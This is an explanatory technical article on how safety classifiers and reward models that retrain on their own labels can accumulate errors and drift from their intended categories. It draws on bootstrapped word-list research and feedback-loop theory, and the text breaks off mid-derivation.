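# Error amplification and category drift in self-trained safety classifiers and reward models

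## How a classifier or reward model comes to train on its own labels

A safety classifier sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable under a written policy, and the company that runs a chatbot uses it to block harmful requests and replies. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores. Both models learn from labelled examples. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers sometimes ask people to label only a small first batch, called the seed examples, and let the model label more. Self-training means retraining a model on examples that it, or an earlier version of it, has labelled. Mistakes from one round can then become training data for the next, until a category such as "incitement to violence" covers content that nobody meant it to include.

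### What the two kinds of model take in and give out

A safety classifier takes in a user's prompt, or a prompt and the reply to it. The simplest output is one word, safe or unsafe. Many classifiers also give the type of harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses 14 harm types and can assign several to the same text. Most recent classifiers are themselves language models. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, receives the policy, a list of nine categories and the conversation (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It returns a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category, and for replies it also returns whether the chatbot refused. The label usually comes from a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged.

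Developers train such a classifier by showing it texts labeled with the right answer and adjusting its weights to make that answer more probable. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. These examples set the boundary between safe and unsafe, even when the classifier's instructions state the policy. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training set led the classifier to label some borderline texts safe that it had previously labeled unsafe, although the written policy had not changed. In a self-training loop, the model's own output helps determine the mix of safe and unsafe examples.

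A reward model takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and gives back a single number, $r(x,y)$. People find it hard to put a number on a response and easier to say which of two is better, so the training data are comparisons. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

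Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response labelled as better and $y_r$ is the other. The loss is 0.13 when $y_c$ leads by two points and 2.13 when $y_r$ does.

Only the difference between scores matters in a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a proxy that the comparisons leave underdetermined where the data are thin. Unlike a classifier, a reward model therefore has no category with a boundary, but the quality its scores are supposed to track, such as harmlessness, can also drift.

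### The loop

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes self-training as one of the earliest methods in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The method has five steps.

1. Train a first model on the seed examples.
2. Run this model on unlabelled examples and take its answers as labels. These are self-labels; most papers write "pseudo-labels".
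3. Select some of them, usually those on which the model is most confident.
4. Retrain on the seeds and the selected self-labels together.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

In textbook self-training, the loop ends when no unlabelled examples remain or none passes the selection. A deployed classifier receives new traffic every day, so its loop can run for as long as the operator likes. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same steps to pairs of responses.

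The method depends on step 3. Amini and colleagues note that if the model labelled everything at once and then retrained on all of it, the result would perform exactly like the first model, since it would only have learned to reproduce that model's answers. The threshold is hard to choose, because a low one lets in many wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on the model's confidence, which may be skewed because it is based on so few seeds.

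Apart from a term that penalises complexity, the retrained model $h$ in step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{seeds}} \ell\big(h(x), y\big) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{\text{self-labelled}} \ell\big(h(x), \tilde{y}\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of seeds and self-labelled examples, $\tilde{y}$ is a self-label and $\gamma$ sets how much the self-labels count. Nothing in the second sum registers whether $\tilde{y}$ is true. Some self-labels will be false; Amini and colleagues call this inherent to any self-training algorithm.

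When a reward model labels a preference pair itself, it always marks the response it already scores higher as the winner. The Bradley-Terry loss on that pair can then fall only if the gap between the two scores widens. If the model ranked the pair wrongly, training on it pushes the model further in the wrong direction, unless other examples outweigh this effect.

The usual justification for the loop assumes that examples close together in a dense cluster share a label, and that the true boundary runs through the sparse regions between clusters. Unlabelled examples show where those regions are. For safety, this assumption is plausible when, say, one copied attack text turns up in thousands of slightly different messages. It is much less plausible where harmful and harmless requests share their wording. The Qwen Team paired a request to make a bomb with one to make a cake so that the classifier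 would not learn to treat the verb as a sign of danger. A loop that starts from a few seed examples has no such pairs unless somebody writes them.

The most obvious reason to accept the risk is that AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. As of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human preference label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. If safety labels cost about the same, labeling a training set the size of Qwen3Guard's would cost well over $1 million with humans and under $12,000 with AI.

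Harmful content is also rare, so collecting examples of it through human labeling costs more than the price per label suggests. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm. An annotator would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen prompts to find one.

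Attackers write new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot past its safety training, faster than people can label them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and did not retrain it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how well a classifier performs, and it can do well on one and badly on another. The counts below are invented, but the category's frequency is the one Markov and colleagues found for self-harm.

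| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the category | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Acceptable | 1,000 | 98,960 | 99,960 |
| Total | 1,036 | 98,964 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of the category's items that the classifier flags, which here is 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, which is 1,000 of 99,960, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, which is 36 of 1,036, or 3.5%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

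Even with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the classifier blocks 1,000 acceptable messages (over-blocking). The effect on self-training is worse, because a developer who fed every flagged message back as a new example of self-harm would be adding 1,000 false examples to 36 true ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring messages helps, but how much depends on whether the wrong flags score lower than the right ones.

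Precision also changes with the mix of traffic, even when the true and false positive rates stay the same. The benchmark from Piet and colleagues has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests, so about one item in six is a jailbreak. At that proportion, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% give a precision of about 95%. On traffic where jailbreaks are rare, a classifier with the same rates could be training on positive labels that are mostly wrong.

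### Drift, shift and a change of policy

Suppose a chat service forbids instructions for making explosives but allows all other discussion of explosives. In March its classifier flags one message in a thousand, and in September it flags three in a thousand.

Perhaps people are sending different messages, with more requests for recipes, some disguised as role-play. This change in the inputs is called distribution shift, though security papers often call it concept drift. The right label for any given message is the same as in March. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of prompts may change over time but the probability of each label given a particular prompt does not.

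The flag rate can also rise when the messages have changed little, because the classifier has begun to flag questions about firework displays and quarry blasting, which the policy still allows. This is category drift, in which the category the classifier applies moves away from the intended one over several rounds of self-labels. The category can also narrow. A classifier that came to flag only requests containing the word "bomb" would have drifted just as far, but its flag rate would have fallen.

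Or the operator may have decided in June to also forbid instructions for home-made fireworks, so flagging them is now correct. Someone has to update the model to reflect this deliberate change of policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that classifiers with a fixed set of categories need relabelling or retraining before they can handle new ones.

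Let $q$ be the mix of incoming messages, $c(x)$ the intended label of message $x$, and $h(x)$ the label the classifier gives it. Distribution shift is a change in $q$, and a policy change is a change in $c$. Category drift is a change in $h$ that moves it further from $c$ while $c$ stays fixed.

Distribution shift and category drift can't be distinguished by the flag rate alone, and each contributes to the other. When traffic shifts to content that the seed examples never covered, the model's first labels for it are little better than guesses, and the model trains on them in the next round as if they were correct. So retraining, the remedy for distribution shift, can also cause category drift.

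Differences in policy are easily mistaken for errors, and the Qwen3Guard results show roughly how large the effect can be. The classifier has a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On ToxicChat, a public set of prompts, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, it has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Both modes use the same weights, so a gap of 14 or 15 points can come entirely from where the test set's labellers drew the line between safe and unsafe.

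A misplaced boundary does not prove self-training either. Earlier versions of OpenAI's moderation model, which got most of its labels from people, classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues attribute such errors to bias and imbalance in the training data. Before attributing a strange flag to self-training, one has to check whether the model also raised it before the loop began.

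### Where the label comes from

Papers describe models as improving themselves in very different training setups. Error depends most on how much of each label comes from the model being trained.

People label the first month of data for Piet and colleagues' detector. After that, the detector produces all the new labels itself and retrains on them every week, and no person corrects them.

Several other Qwen models first vote on each label in Qwen3Guard's training data. Their combined severity labels reach an F1 above 0.9 against a small set labelled by people. The team then splits the data in two, trains models on one half and uses them to relabel the other. No model labels the examples it has just learned from, but the labels still come from one family of models trained on one body of data. The policy defines the label "controversial", but in practice a text receives it in this step when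 a strict and a loose version of the model disagree. Co-training, in which two classifiers take turns labelling data for each other, is similar, and Amini and colleagues regard it as a form of self-training.

Labels can also come from a separate model. This is common for reward models, whose preference data often rely on language models' judgments, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes. The security company Sangfor also updates its guardrail this way, using other models to write and check the examples, as Ming, Chen and colleagues report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). The model being trained, or student, picks up the mistakes of the teacher model that labels its data. But as long as the teacher stays fixed, those mistakes do not increase when the student gets worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers the rule of thumb that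 human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Noise partly cancels out over many examples, but bias does not, and biased labels can seem high-quality because they agree with one another.

In some systems, people assign every label and the model only selects which items they see. OpenAI's system scored production traffic with its latest model and sent annotators a random sample, along with samples of items that scored high or near 0.5. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that three people independently labelled each item for IBM's model of the same name, and that a second phase used the model to pick the 1,000 examples on which it was least certain. In such systems, a model's errors can keep items from reaching the annotators, but they cannot become labels directly. If the model scores a harmful message as certainly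 safe, the message will never be among its uncertain cases, and only a random sample could catch it.

OpenAI's team also split its training data in two and used a model trained on each half to check the labels in the other, much as the Qwen Team did later. In Qwen3Guard, the model's answer could replace the label when the two disagreed, but OpenAI's team only flagged the item. People then audited a portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, the team sent all the flagged items to be relabelled.

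So evidence about one of these arrangements does not transfer to another without an argument. Markov and colleagues report that letting the model choose examples found as much as 22 times more undesired content than random sampling and improved performance on rare categories up to tenfold. These gains support letting a model choose what people label, but not letting it do the labelling, because all of them depended on human judgement. Likewise, if a self-labelling detector drifts, that does not discredit Granite Guardian's procedure. To apply a finding from one system to another, one would have to show that in both, the current model's mistakes produce the wrong labels, which are then used to train it in the next round.

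## How a category grown from seed examples takes in unrelated content

Language-processing researchers encountered this feedback in the 1990s, in programs that built word lists from a few examples. Each category was just a list, so anyone could read it and see where the words stopped fitting the subject.

### Word lists grown from five seeds

In 1997 Riloff and Shepherd, in *A Corpus-Based Approach for Building Semantic Lexicons*, described a program that needed only five example words per category. For weapons these were bomb, dynamite, explosives, gun and rifle. The corpus was 1,700 texts, mainly reports of terrorist and military events. Members of a category often stand next to each other in a sentence, as in "lions and tigers and bears", so the program looked at the nearest noun on either side of each seed. It scored every noun $W$ for a category $C$ by

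$$\text{score}(W,C)=\frac{\text{occurrences of } W \text{ next to a seed of } C}{\text{occurrences of } W \text{ in the corpus}}$$

The program then added the five best nouns to the seeds and started again. After eight rounds it printed a ranked list for a person to prune. Riloff and Shepherd considered having someone check the five new words in every round, but wanted to see how well the program did without help.

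Riloff and Shepherd's top 45 words for weapons include AK-47, grenades and mortars, but also movie, theater, clothing and boots. Two judges rated the top 200 words in each category. At least one judge gave the highest rating to 34 of the weapon words, but to only 10 of the energy words. Riloff and Shepherd think the corpus probably had too little about energy. When a category has too little text, they write, wrong words become seeds in the early rounds and "quickly derail the feedback loop". The lists are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because "movie" may have entered the weapons list by appearing next to a correct seed in the first round.

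In 2007, Curran, Murphy and Scholz gave category drift in a word list the name semantic drift. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers once it contains Iris and Rose.

### One round of the loop

In 1999, Riloff and Jones changed the procedure so that the program learned patterns as well as words. A pattern is a stretch of text with a gap for a term, such as the two words before the gap and the two words after it.

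1. Find all the patterns in which words from the list occur.
2. Rank these patterns, for example by how many words on the list they match, and keep the best few.
3. Find all the other words that fill the gap in those patterns.
4. Rank these words, add the best few to the list, and return to step 1.

Some patterns are much better evidence than others of what kind of word fills the gap. *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition* (McIntosh and Curran, 2008) sorted the patterns that bootstrapping programs had learned from medical texts. "Pharmacokinetics of X in patients" is good evidence that X is a drug. "Mechanism of X action" fits a drug or a protein, and "compared with X for the" fits almost anything.

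Unrelated content can therefore enter through an ambiguous word, such as Rose, or through a loose pattern. *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that builds a list of tourist destinations starting from Geneva and Bali. The program eventually learns that these names occur with "pictures" and "photos", and is then likely to add Britney Spears.

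General patterns also become more dangerous as the list grows. McIntosh and Curran observed that in later rounds these patterns moved into the top few and the precise early ones lost their influence. This is to be expected when patterns are ranked by how many listed words they match, because a longer list gives a general pattern more to match. McIntosh and Curran's program keeps every pattern it has selected in a pool, so the early ones continue to contribute.

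### Why the seeds stop mattering

Komachi and colleagues asked where such a loop ends up if nobody stops it. They simplified Espresso, a program Pantel and Pennacchiotti published in 2006, so that it scores all words and patterns in every round, discards none, and runs until the scores stop changing.

Let $M$ be a table with a row for each pattern and a column for each word (the paper's term is "instance"), whose entries record how strongly the two are associated. The vector $i_0$ has a 1 for each seed and a 0 for every other word. A round computes pattern scores $p = Mi$ from the word scores, then new word scores $M^{\top}p$ from the pattern scores. Apart from rescaling, the program has multiplied the word scores by $M^{\top}M$. After $n$ rounds they are

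$$i_n = A^n i_0, \qquad A = \frac{1}{|I||P|}\,M^{\top}M$$

where $|I|$ and $|P|$ are the numbers of words and patterns. The matrix $A$ is the same in every round, and the seeds enter the calculation only once, at the start.

A small invented example shows the consequence. The seed is "rifle", and there are four patterns. One matches rifle and magazine, one magazine and newspaper, one magazine and journal, and one newspaper and journal. If every match counts as 1, then, with the words in the order rifle, magazine, newspaper, journal,

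$$M^{\top}M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&3&1&1\\0&1&2&1\\0&1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal gives the number of patterns that match each word, and the other entries give the number that two words share. Without rescaling, which does not affect the ranking, the scores develop like this:

| Round | rifle | magazine | newspaper | journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
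| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 7 | 7 |

By round three, all the periodicals outrank the seed. The table $M$ is correct, since "magazine" occurs in texts about guns and in texts about the press. But "magazine" has more connections to press terms, and each round moves more of the score to them.

After six rounds rifle holds 11% of the total score, magazine 40%, and newspaper and journal 25% each. Starting from "journal" instead gives 11%, 39%, 25% and 25%. To see why the two runs meet, write the seed vector as a sum of the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $A$, the directions that multiplication by $A$ only stretches:

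$$A^n i_0 = c_1\lambda_1^n v_1 + c_2\lambda_2^n v_2 + \dots$$

The seeds determine only the coefficients $c_k$. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest stretching factor, $\lambda_1^n$ eventually becomes much larger than the other $\lambda_k^n$, and the ranking becomes that of $v_1$, whatever the seeds were. In the example, $\lambda_1$ is about 4.56 and $\lambda_2$ is 2, so the differences between seeds lose more than half their relative weight in each round.

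Komachi and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as HITS, Kleinberg's method for ranking web pages by their links. HITS has the same defect, called topic drift, in which pages on the dominant topic rank highest regardless of the query.

The result holds only if the words form one connected network and the program carries all of them forward, without selecting among them, until it converges. If no pattern matched both "rifle" and "magazine", the whole score would stay on "rifle", but the list would never grow.

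Komachi and colleagues tested the prediction on the word "bank", using 394 occurrences that people had labelled with one of ten senses. The most frequent sense in their account is the bank of a river. For each test occurrence, they ran the loop with that occurrence as the only seed, then predicted its sense from the majority sense among the highest-scoring training occurrences. From the ninth round on, simplified Espresso predicted the river sense for every test occurrence.

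They also ran a filtered version closer to the real program. It kept only the 100 best occurrences and 20 best patterns at first, then raised these limits by 100 and 1, respectively, in each round. The table gives recall in per cent and includes two graph methods that the same paper proposes.

| Method | River sense | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Espresso | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered, run to convergence | 100.0 | 30.2 |
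| Filtered, stopped at round seven | 94.4 | 67.4 |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1 | 65.1 |
| Regularised Laplacian | 92.1 | 62.8 |

Selecting the most confident items slowed the drift but did not stop it. Round seven had the highest test score, but someone without a labelled test set would not know to stop there.

On all the nouns in the same benchmark, filtered Espresso reached a recall of 46.9% at convergence, below the 54.5% that always guessing the most frequent sense would have scored. Komachi and colleagues suspect that their weighting of the matches was responsible, because with those weights the leading eigenvector need not correspond to the most frequent sense. A category drifts towards the most densely connected part of the table of associations, which is not necessarily what is most common and may be harder to predict.

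### Giving less weight to distant connections

The two graph methods in the table also let scores travel through shared patterns, but they reduce the influence of long chains. For the von Neumann kernel, Komachi and colleagues take $A = M^{\top}M$ and compute

$$K_\beta = A\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\beta^n A^n = A(I-\beta A)^{-1}, \qquad 0 \le \beta < \frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

The column for a seed gives every word's score. A small $\beta$ favours words that share a pattern with the seed, while a large $\beta$ also lets in words connected to it only through other words.

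In the rifle example, $\beta = 0.1$ gives rifle 1.30, magazine 1.68, and newspaper and journal 0.24 each. At $\beta = 0.2$, just under the limit of 0.22, newspaper and journal have 4.17 each, and the seed, rifle, is again behind them at 3.33.

The regularised Laplacian also takes weight away from words that are connected to a great many others. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A$, it is

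$$R_\beta = (I+\beta L)^{-1}, \qquad L = D - A$$

For the same example, $\beta = 1$ gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Even at $\beta = 10$, rifle still has the highest value, 0.31, compared with 0.24 for magazine.

On all the nouns, recall was 67.2% for the von Neumann kernel, 67.1% for the Laplacian, and 66.5% for Filtered Espresso stopped at its best round. The kernels' gain over a well-timed stop is tiny, so their main advantage is that nobody has to decide when to stop. They still require a choice of $\beta$, which drastically changed the von Neumann kernel's results, while the Laplacian's stayed stable over a wide range. Komachi and colleagues left open whether either method would work as well for lists of names, where programs usually keep everything they have added and where drift seems to be worse.

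### Growing several categories at once

Curran, Murphy and Scholz tried to stop drift with mutual exclusion bootstrapping, in which a program grows lists for several categories in parallel and assumes that no word or pattern belongs to more than one of them. If the program selects the same pattern for two lists in a round, it drops the pattern permanently. If it selects the same word for two lists, it adds the word to neither in that round.

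If a second list started from "newspaper" in the rifle example, both it and the weapons list would select "magazine" in round one. Neither list would then get the word, so the weapons list would not pick up periodicals through it.

The clearest measurement of what this adds comes from Huang and Riloff's *Inducing Domain-specific Semantic Class Taggers from (Almost) Nothing* (2010). They trained classifiers instead of building lists, which makes their experiment more like safety systems. The classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary in feature space, and the texts were veterinarians' posts on a message board. The six categories included animals, drugs and medical tests, and most had ten seed words.

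In one version, each of the six classifiers was self-trained independently. In the other, examples that one classifier labelled as positive also became negative examples for the other five. On 100 posts labelled by experts, the independent classifiers reached 58% recall and 81% precision, while those in the second version reached 75% recall and 78% precision.

The independent classifiers stopped after 13 rounds because they ran out of examples they were confident about, while the competing classifiers continued for 45. The independent classifiers did not show the low precision expected from semantic drift. When Huang and Riloff lowered the confidence threshold to zero, these classifiers lasted 35 rounds and still had a precision of 79%. Competition seems to have helped mostly by supplying new negative examples, which kept the learning going. It did not protect every category equally, and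 precision for medical tests fell from 77% after the first round to 65% at the end.

Huang and Riloff also tried copying a label to every occurrence of the same word in a discussion thread, which multiplies the error if the label is wrong. They copied only labels with very high confidence, but precision for drugs still fell from 78% to 70%. Precision recovered once they added other features.

When categories are lists of words, making them mutually exclusive delays drift more than it prevents it. McIntosh and Curran's 2008 program grew ten biomedical categories in competition with each other, along with four more to keep them apart. When they evaluated it again in 2009, its precision fell from 90.3% for the first 200 words in a category to 62.0% for words 801 to 1,000.

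The four extra categories in that program were amino acids, animals, body parts and organisms. Their only purpose was to collect words that would otherwise have ended up in the lists for mutations, cells or diseases, and the program discarded their lists afterwards. Such categories are called negative or stop categories. In *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, McIntosh (2010) found that they raised a later version of the program's average precision over the first 1,000 words from 68.6% to 82.8%.

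A second expert independently chose seven negative categories, which gave 77.8%, so the choice of expert changed the result by five points. An expert spent about 15 days finding suitable categories and tuning their seeds by trial and error. The organisms category exists only because the other negative categories had caused new drift in the list of diseases.

McIntosh then tried to automate the search. Her program looks for a cluster of similar words among those a drift filter has rejected, and uses that cluster as the seed of a new negative category. She reports that this comes close to the expert's results. But the program can only respond to drift that the filter has detected.

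That filter, which McIntosh and Curran introduced in 2009, rejects a candidate that resembles the latest additions much more than the earliest ones. Using it during the loop raised precision for words 801 to 1,000 from 62.0% to 79.3%, while applying it to the finished list left precision at 62.1%. When wrong words were removed at the end, other wrong words moved up to replace them. Rejecting them during the loop also kept out the words they would have brought in. Of the word-list experiments described here, this comparison is the best evidence that errors cause further errors.

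McIntosh and Curran also tried bagging, running the program many times from different seeds and combining the resulting lists by vote. They drew 50 sets of seeds from the program's own first list, so the method needed no further human labels. Precision over the first 1,000 words rose from 78.6% to 81.0%. The same procedure lowered the precision of Basilisk, another program that enforces exclusion less strictly, from 66.7% to 62.3%. Bagging with seeds that people had confirmed raised Basilisk's precision to 78.2%. Voting can cancel mistakes that differ from run to run, but if many of the seeds are wrong, the runs are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

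These experiments also qualify the claim that the seeds do not matter. McIntosh and Curran gave their own program ten random sets of correct seeds, and its precision over the first 100 words ranged from 79.3% to 93.5%. Lists from different seeds shared on average only 47% of their first 500 words. The program stops selecting words long before convergence, so the seeds still affect its lists.

In 2010, Carlson and colleagues extended the parallel approach from categories to relations, such as which person was born in which country. Their system, NELL, builds a knowledge base from web documents. Because relations link categories, they allow a further kind of constraint. If a program learns that someone was born in a place, that place should be in its list of places and not in its list of people. Without such checks, relations are no less prone to drift than words. *Knowledge Base Population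 using Semantic Label Propagation* (Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues, 2015) describes semantic drift as a fundamental problem for programs that learn relations from seeds, and one that worsens with more rounds.

### Where mutual exclusion fails

The assumption that every item belongs to only one category is false, as its inventors knew. *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran, 2007) gives the example of nationalities and languages, since "French" is both. The program either discards the word or adds it to whichever list reaches it first. It also loses good patterns, because a pattern that reliably picks out languages still conflicts with the nationality category if the words it finds are also nationalities.

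How much unrelated content gets in depends on the category. For single-word proper names, accuracy over the first 50 words was as high as 78%. Murphy and Curran then tried common nouns, using the 25 broad noun classes in the dictionary database WordNet, and average accuracy dropped to 44%. It was 98% for locations, 96% for food and 92% for animals, but 22% for relations and 12% for cognition. To explain the drop, Murphy and Curran point to the many senses of common nouns and to classes whose members do not occur in similar contexts. A lack of competing categories is unlikely to be the reason, since the 25 classes cover nearly the whole range of nouns.

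Safety categories routinely overlap. A threat to publish someone's home address is both harassment and a violation of privacy. If every positive example of harassment became a negative example of a privacy violation, as in Huang and Riloff's scheme, the loop would produce wrong labels even when each classifier was right about its own category. Treating categories as mutually exclusive is easier to defend for "safe" and "unsafe", because content cannot be both under a single policy.

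Mutual exclusion also doesn't stop a list from drifting into a category that nobody has named. The proper-name categories that Murphy and Curran used leave large gaps, and a list can take in words from those gaps without conflicting with another category. Adding stop categories raised their average accuracy over the first 50 words from 69% to 75%. But someone has to know which categories to add, and people usually learn this by seeing a list drift.

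For a classifier meant to catch instructions for making explosives, the missing neighbours would be topics such as firework displays and quarry blasting. A 2003 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which McIntosh describes, suggests that a single general "safe" category would help, but not enough. When they compiled lists of diseases and locations, one negative category, seeded with the ten most frequent unrelated nouns, improved precision substantially. Six negative categories aimed at known sources of drift improved performance by about another 20%.

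### From word lists to neural classifiers

Self-training works in much the same way for a word list and a safety classifier. *Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation* (Whitney and Sarkar, 2012) describes training a classifier from a few seed rules as spreading labels from example to example through the features they share. These features connect texts in the same way that patterns connect words in the rifle example.

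Their own illustration shows what can go wrong. The classifier sorts names into people, organisations and locations using an ordered list of rules, each of which assigns a label to a feature. A rule's score is roughly the share of examples with that feature that currently carry that label. After five rounds, the list contains a rule that "New York Stock Exchange" is a location, although most people would call it an organisation. The rule scores 0.99996, slightly higher than the rule learned for California. The score measures how consistent the loop's labels are with each other, so a false rule can have a nearly perfect score.

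This much should also apply to a neural classifier, which spreads labels to texts that resemble those already labelled and whose confidence after retraining partly reflects its own earlier answers. A text that shares features with two subjects can carry a label from one to the other, as "magazine" does, and a category drifts less where someone has supplied examples from outside it. None of these experiments used a neural classifier, so this is an inference from how the loop works.

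The eigenvector result is harder to apply to neural networks because it depends on multiplying by the same matrix in every round. Retraining a neural network changes its features, and with them how similar any two texts are. The network's output also does not depend linearly on its training labels. The analysis by Komachi and colleagues therefore does not imply that such a classifier must end up with the same category whatever the seeds were.

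Simplified Espresso also uses the seeds only in the first round, while textbook self-training keeps them in the training set every round. Even in the linear case, adding the seed vector back in each round changes the result. With $i_{n+1} = i_0 + \beta A i_n$ and $\beta$ below $1/\lambda_1$, the scores converge to $(I-\beta A)^{-1}i_0$, which depends on the seeds. In the rifle example with $\beta = 0.1$, rifle ends at 1.13, magazine at 0.17, and newspaper and journal at 0.02. The weight of the self-labels, $\gamma$ in the training objective of Amini and colleagues, plays a similar role for a classifier, but no equally simple threshold separates safe values from unsafe ones.

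Ambiguous words should cause less trouble for a classifier than for a word list, because "magazine" is either on the list or not, while a classifier labels each text separately. Even Huang and Riloff's simple classifiers could treat "lab" as a dog in one post and a laboratory in another. Harmful and harmless requests that share their wording remain a harder case.

A word list can only get longer, so its errors widen the category, whereas a classifier can also learn to reject things and make its category too narrow. The independent classifiers in Huang and Riloff's experiment were fairly precise but missed a large part of their categories. A safety classifier that trains on its own labels could fail in the same way, by learning only the obvious cases.

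## When retraining multiplies errors and when it corrects them

Some word lists kept to their subject for hundreds of words, while others lost it within a few rounds. A recursion with two numbers shows how one procedure can produce either result. Let $e_t$ be a classifier's error after round $t$, and suppose that

$$e_{t+1} = a + b\,e_t$$

Each round adds a fixed error $a$, and each unit of error in the current labels leads to $b$ units in the next model. No real loop keeps $a$ and $b$ constant, so this is only an illustration. In the table, $a$ is 1%.

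| Round | $b=0.8$, starting at 0% | $b=0.8$, starting at 20% | $b=1.2$, starting at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 14.6% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 26.0% |

With $b = 0.8$, the error settles at $a/(1-b)$, or 5%, wherever it starts, so retraining worsens a classifier that starts below 5% error and improves one that starts above it. With $b = 1.2$, the error reaches 26% after ten rounds and keeps growing. The limit is very sensitive to $b$ near 1, rising from 10% at $b = 0.9$ to 20% at $b = 0.95$. The upper bound on $\beta$ in Komachi and colleagues' kernel was a condition of this kind, because it made the contribution of chains shrink as they got longer.

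Much of the theory of self-training can be read as an argument about the size of $b$.

### Fresh human labels limit the damage

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models whose labels end up on the internet and are later used as training data. In its example, some users of a photo-tagging program write their own tags, others accept the program's, and the developer later collects both.

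The first model learns from $n_0$ examples labelled by people. Each round adds $m$ new examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, keeps all the older data, and trains a new model from scratch. The inputs always come from the same distribution, so only the labels can change.

Taori and Hashimoto track the average of a bias statistic $\phi(x,y)$, such as the share of images labelled "dog". For a safety classifier, it could be the share of messages that mention fireworks and carry the label "harmful". A training procedure is *consistently calibrated* if its models reproduce this average from their training data to within $\delta$. The condition must hold for every way $Q$ of labelling the same distribution of inputs:

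$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim Q^n,\;f\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}\big[\,Q\phi-\widehat{Q}(f)\phi\,\big]\Big|\le\delta$$

Here $Q\phi$ is the average of $\phi$ under the labels in $Q$, and $\widehat{Q}(f)\phi$ is its average under the labels that the trained model $f$ gives to the same inputs. The expectation is over the $n$ training examples and any randomness in the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$. Because the definition compares only averages, a model that flagged a thousand wrong messages in place of a thousand right ones would still be perfectly calibrated for the overall flag rate. An operator therefore has to choose $\phi$ for the particular kind of drift they are concerned about.

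If $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset grows, the stability theorem gives this bound for every round $t$:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{f_t}\big[P_0\phi-\widehat{P}_0(f_t)\phi\big]\Big|\le(1+S_t)\,\delta_{n_0}\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta_{n_0}$$

$P_0$ is the original distribution with human labels, and $\delta_{n_0}$ is the calibration error at the initial dataset size. The number $S_t$ starts at $S_0 = 0$ and follows a recursion of its own, in which $n_t = n_0 + t(m+k)$ is the size of the dataset in round $t$:

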